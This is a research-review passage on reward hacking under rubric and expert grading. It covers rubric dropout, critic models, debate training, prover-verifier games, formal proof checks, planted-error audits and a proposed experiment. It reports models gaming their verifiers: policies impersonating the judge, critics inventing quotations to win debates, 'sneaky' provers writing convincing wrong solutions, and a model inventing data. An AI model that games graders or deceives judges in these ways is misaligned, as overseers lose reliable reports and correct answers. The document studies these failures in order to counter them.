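In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a repair that needs far fewer resources. At each training step, they ignored a random part of every rubric, usually 30% or 50% of its criteria. They used the same reduced rubric for every answer to a question, which kept comparisons fair. The idea is that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as a tidy list of headings that counts as "well organised", no longer earns a reward every time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well whichever criteria remain.

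The researchers trained a policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They then tested it on HealthBench's hardest questions, where a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers against the physicians' criteria. Without the repair, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test answers rose to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% without the repair and 30.1% when the researchers dropped half of the criteria.

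In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the repair and 16.4 points with it. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It barely changed the policy's best score, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from it.

The repair helped most on criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. With half of all criteria dropped, the policy met 44.0% of the criteria about taking the patient's context into account with the repair and 31.3% without it. Both figures, like the others, come from a single run.

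Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which worked somewhat better. When they instead concentrated the reward on the criteria that best separated the policy's answers, the late score averaged 27.0%, lower than with no repair. This may be because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

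Dropping criteria can't help with something that no criterion mentions, so the rubric also has to grow or change as the policy does, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for incomplete objectives. Chen and colleagues' survey describes DR Tulu, a system for training research assistants that checks for new exploits during training and adds rules to penalise them. Another system in the survey, StitchCUDA, also runs the program that the policy has written, so code that satisfies the rubric but doesn't work gets no reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's answers to adapt the rubric.

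Xia and colleagues instead compare the rubric with overall preferences between answers, and try to recover qualities that influence those preferences but have no criterion. They also have answers compete on each quality separately, so that a gain in one can't as easily hide a loss in another. Both changes improved results in chat, science and medicine. But the comparison can reveal a missing quality only if that quality influenced the preferences. If the graders who supplied them didn't notice that a dose was wrong, the comparison can't reveal that the rubric should have checked it.

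## Helping experts grade and auditing what they approve

Developers can help experts see more before they give a verdict, and can audit what the experts approved afterwards.

Whether help lets an expert catch an error depends on why the expert missed it. A physician who overlooked the name of a nonexistent brain part will probably agree once someone points it out, but one who still follows an outdated guideline may reject the objection even if it is correct.

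### Critics that comment on the answer

A critic model reads the question and the answer and lists possible problems for the expert to consider while grading. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a model at OpenAI to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of those programs, and the ratings became the critic's reward. Because the raters knew about at least one real bug, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded thorough.

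The contractors who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs and took about 50 minutes per review. The critic still caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

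Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. So the contractors helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, while the critic largely determined which problems were raised.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem and a contractor rechecked the answer, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a written objection may have swayed some contractors.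 Even so, the first contractors had evidently missed serious problems that people could recognise once they saw them.

A critic trained this way helps more with errors that experts overlook through inattention than with errors they wouldn't recognize as errors. The contractors inserted only bugs they could think of, and they had no reason to reward an objection they didn't understand. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and add new, consistent ones. They didn't train a policy on critic-assisted labels, but assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

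The worked example with invented acceptance rates suggests when that assumption fails. Suppose a critic halves the rates at which the expert accepts obvious and subtle errors. That helps on questions the policy can answer. On questions it can't answer, the expert still accepts subtle errors 12 times as often as obvious ones, so the mix of errors shifts as fast as before. To slow that shift, the critic has to reduce the acceptance rate for subtle errors by a larger factor than the rate for obvious ones.

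### Debate during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, tests debate during reinforcement learning on hard competition-style mathematics problems. The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution, and the same model, in a second role, writes a short critique. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) that is not trained, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes for "right", and the critic's is the share for "wrong". The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained on them.

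They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 75% of answers are right and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones, its verdicts are correct 72.5% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text impersonating other participants, such as the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the coefficient took much longer to fall, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

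| Training reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain closes about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The stability is more valuable, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was hardest to exploit when the solver could reply to the critique, easier with the critique alone, and easiest with no critique. With the reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critique. Adding the reply did not help the normal judge. An expert with two minutes per answer may be closer to the weakened judge, so debate may help most when experts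 have little time to grade.

The critics were still dishonest, though. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Instructions to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded winning. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The limit fixed this, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

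In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for judging solutions against the correct answers, and it learned to tell right from wrong quite accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A debate can therefore fail even if the critic can detect the error, because the critic isn't rewarded for an objection that the judge won't accept. An expert with an outdated belief would train the critic not to challenge that belief. And since one model plays both roles here, nobody challenges a mistake that it makes in both.

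Related results from 2026 are mixed. According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues also found that debate training raised accuracy, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the DeepMind team's own preliminary runs, a critic that was not trained alongside the policy did no better than no critic. If that holds more widely, a fixed critic like those from 2024 would lose much of its value once a policy was trained against it.

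### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also change the answer itself so that errors are easier for the expert to spot. This may be necessary because rewarding only correctness can make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics with correctness as the only reward. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than before.

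The team then trained the model in alternating rounds with a much smaller model, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. In a "helpful" role, the large model earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the same model earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
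4. The wrong but convincing solutions go into the verifier's next round of training.

Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier. The helpful model ended up less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a loss of accuracy the researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid it by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers.

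The verifier also became harder to fool. After the first round, freshly trained attackers failed to fool a verifier trained with a hundredth of the large model's compute within 8,000 steps. A verifier as large as the model it checked did not improve in this way. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a model similar to the verifier can predict its mistakes more easily.

A checkable answer shows an expert the steps they might otherwise fill in from memory. It doesn't supply knowledge the expert lacks, so an expert who doesn't know that a guideline is outdated will still approve a clear argument based on it. The method also needs ground truth to decide which solutions are correct during training. Developers who have ground truth can already train on it, so the open question is whether models that learn to write checkable answers in mathematics will also write them in subjects like medicine.

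### Simple help that made no difference

Simple aids can fail even when people take them seriously. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two such aids in *Confirmation bias*, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants were mostly not experts in these subjects. They knew the AI system was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

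In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with an older OpenAI model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They answered 73% correctly, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned analysis. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. Reading both sides did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

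The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then spending about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help.

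Doing research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They apparently found support for some of its claims and counted this in favour of its conclusion. Ten other people, who never saw the AI's answers, also got 73% right overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the answers.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people assisted by a model outperformed both people and models alone. On factual questions, people may have done so just by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise. This works as long as people know things that the model doesn't. It can't catch errors on questions where the expert has to rely on the model, which is where blind-spot errors occur. In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, the team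 cautions that its negative results cover only these simple aids and are little evidence about more elaborate ones such as debate.

Real experts might have used the list better, but a physician grading an answer just outside their specialty is in much the same position as these participants, and usually sees the model's answer first.

### Checks that do not depend on the expert

Experts can audit non-experts by grading the same answers again. Nobody can audit experts in that way with equally qualified experts, because the second group tends to have the same blind spots. The audit has to bring in something the first graders didn't have:

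| Check | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Results on cases the expert didn't try | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Formal proof | A check of every logical step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Later outcome | Facts that nobody had at the time of grading | Harm that nobody records or that has several possible causes |
| Specialist with more time | Narrower knowledge and a longer look | Mistakes common to the whole specialty |

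*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much such checks help. The researchers collected correct and flawed answers in several subjects and measured how well human experts could tell them apart. To make the flawed programs, they asked GPT-4 to add a subtle bug to working code, then confirmed each bug with existing test cases. Annotators with programming expertise, who had to support their verdicts with their own test cases, accepted only about 2% of the flawed programs.

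Clinicians did far worse when they judged GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but on the questions the researchers considered reliable, they accepted 56% of the wrong answers. This figure is not an estimate of how physicians grade ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain while the exam was American.

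The answer key may also be wrong. Two clinicians independently answered each of the 319 questions, and on 97 of them neither gave the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, so they set these questions aside. In programming, running the code usually settles such disagreements, and a university lecturer had to decide only 32 of 650 cases.

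### What a formal proof found in published mathematics

Formal proof is the strictest of these checks. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by explicit rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include them all, even those that specialists would fill in themselves.

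In October 2026 Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

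The work gives an unusual measure of what experts approve when no training pushes authors towards the experts' blind spots. Most of the errors found were minor. The most serious was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved the theorem another way. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

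The faulty argument had stood for almost 40 years, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). In an earlier lapse, Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete when one part was still missing. Mathematicians supplied that part in 2004, and it took 1,221 pages.

虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) counts 34 major logical discrepancies in the published proof, which would be about one in every 440 pages. None overturned the result. So specialists can keep serious errors rare over a very long text. But the mathematicians who wrote the proof were trying to be right, and many spent years on the material. Expert graders have far less time, and the model they grade is rewarded for whatever they accept.

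Formal checking reduces people's job to confirming that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, because AI systems exploit loopholes and Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness. As an example of what goes wrong without a formal check, the post reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and has since retracted three because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three retracted papers did.

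Few expert judgments can be formally proved. A developer can ask for a formal proof of a theorem or of some properties of a program, but not for a proof that a treatment plan is right.

### Audits with planted errors

Where no formal check exists, developers can plant known errors and count how many the graders catch. This works for human experts, as in the trials with peer reviewers and teachers, and for AI graders that apply experts' rubrics.

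In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) tested seven AI graders in November 2026 on marking student-style data projects against a 26-criterion rubric. Alexander took one good project about earthquakes, made seven copies, planted one fault in each, and had every grader mark each copy three times.

| Planted fault | Average mark from all seven graders |
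|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% |
| Adjustment missing from the model but claimed in the paper | 90% |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% |
| Wrong data source named | 93% |
| Claim to measure cause where the model measures association | 93% |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% |

Six of the seven graders gave the made-up data a zero every time. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed it and gave every copy 100%. The grading instructions required an automatic zero for made-up data, which also prompted the graders to look for it. The other faults had no such rule and lowered marks by at most five points on average, even though a wrong headline result would mislead readers.

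A grader may notice the wrong headline and take only a point or two off one criterion, so a small deduction doesn't prove that it overlooked the fault. Whether it noticed makes little difference to training, because the policy learns from the mark, but an audit for blind spots should also record whether the grader named the fault. *FindTheFlaws* includes such a test. Experts and models found flawed reasoning especially hard to identify when it led to a correct conclusion, although the experts also often described those flaws differently.

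Haiku 4.5 shows the danger of using a grader that shares the policy's blind spot. When it wrote projects, 15 of its 21 first attempts scored zero because they used invented data. GPT-6 Sol gave those 21 attempts an average score of 0%, Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 2%, and Haiku 4.5 gave them 54%.

### Why planted errors make graders look better

When graders' verdicts serve as a training reward, audits with planted errors usually overestimate how many errors the graders catch. People plant errors they can think of, whereas training multiplies whatever errors the graders accept, including kinds that nobody has thought of. In the worked example, the expert accepts 19% of the policy's errors on unsolvable questions before training and 59% after two rounds. An audit that planted errors in the starting proportions would find only the 19% rate, which is accurate for the planted errors but far too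 low for the errors the trained policy makes.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this. They found that people reviewing code caught inserted bugs less easily than natural ones. But an earlier reviewer had caught all the natural bugs in their comparison, so it left out any that reviewers had missed. The contractors had also tried to insert bugs that a critic would overlook, which is a mild form of optimisation.

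Kirchner and colleagues took this further with their sneaky role. In early rounds, its wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, GPT-4 rated most parts of a wrong solution as sound and one part as clearly wrong. Contractors became worse at spotting these errors, but the researchers warn that this test had design flaws. They suggest using such a model to produce planted errors. An audit could train an attacker against a copy of the graders' reward model and show its wrong answers to fresh experts. Recchia and colleagues make a similar suggestion in *FindTheFlaws*, since the errors in their dataset may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive.

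### The missing experiment

None of these audits compares two policies that differ only in who graded them, and nobody seems to have run that experiment with human graders. Programming is a good place to start, because novices and professionals can both judge short programs, and hidden tests can show who was right.

1. Choose problems with thorough test suites that no grader sees. Include some that the starting model solves fairly often and some that it never solves in many attempts.
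2. Have a separate group of professionals grade known wrong programs. Any kind of bug that they accept much more often than others counts as a blind spot. Fix this list before training begins.
3. Have novices and professionals label the same programs, with the same time and tools and the same number of labels.
4. Train one copy of the starting model on the novices' labels and one on the professionals' labels, with identical settings.
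5. Run both copies on new problems, find the wrong programs with the hidden tests, and have people who don't know which copy wrote them sort the bugs by kind.
6. Show the wrong programs to professionals who took no part in the earlier steps, and record how many they accept.

The last step checks whether the list is missing any kinds of error. If fresh experts accept far more of the expert-trained copy's errors but none of the listed kinds has grown, the copy has learned to make a kind of error that experts miss and nobody knew to list.

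| Outcome | Errors outside the blind spot | Blind-spot errors | Blind-spot share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only | Fewer with experts | Fewer with experts | About the same |
| Concentration | Fewer with experts | No more with experts | Higher with experts |
| Displacement | Usually fewer with experts | More with experts, and more than before training | Higher with experts |

Testing for displacement requires a comparison with the starting model. If the expert-trained copy makes more blind-spot errors than the novice-trained copy but fewer than the starting model, expert grading still removed such errors, only less effectively than novice grading. The researchers should also report results on solvable and unsolvable problems separately, since the worked example predicts removal on solvable problems and displacement on unsolvable ones.

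To test the cause, the researchers would train a third copy on the professionals' labels after using the hidden tests to correct every verdict on a blind-spot error. If blind-spot errors rise in the second copy but not in the third, the professionals' misses caused the rise.

The number of answers to audit depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 10% of one copy's answers contain subtle errors and 15% of the other's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

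n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more careful formula gives 686, so about 690 per copy is a sensible target. Telling 10% from 12% would take about 3,840.

Having people review all 1,380 answers would take 1,150 hours at 50 minutes each, the time McAleese's contractors took per answer. That is about as long as experts spent marking proofs in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues. With hidden tests, people need to review only the programs that fail.

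These figures hold only if the answers are independent, and answers from a single training run aren't. Repeated runs with the same graders can end differently, as Zhou's did with Gemma, so two single runs could differ by chance. Suppose the true rate of subtle errors varies between such runs with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. Then even an unlimited number of answers from five runs per grader group would be only as informative as about 500 independent ones, which is too few. Ten runs per group, with 220 answers from each run, would be enough. The researchers would have to train 20 models, but they could reuse the same two sets of labels.
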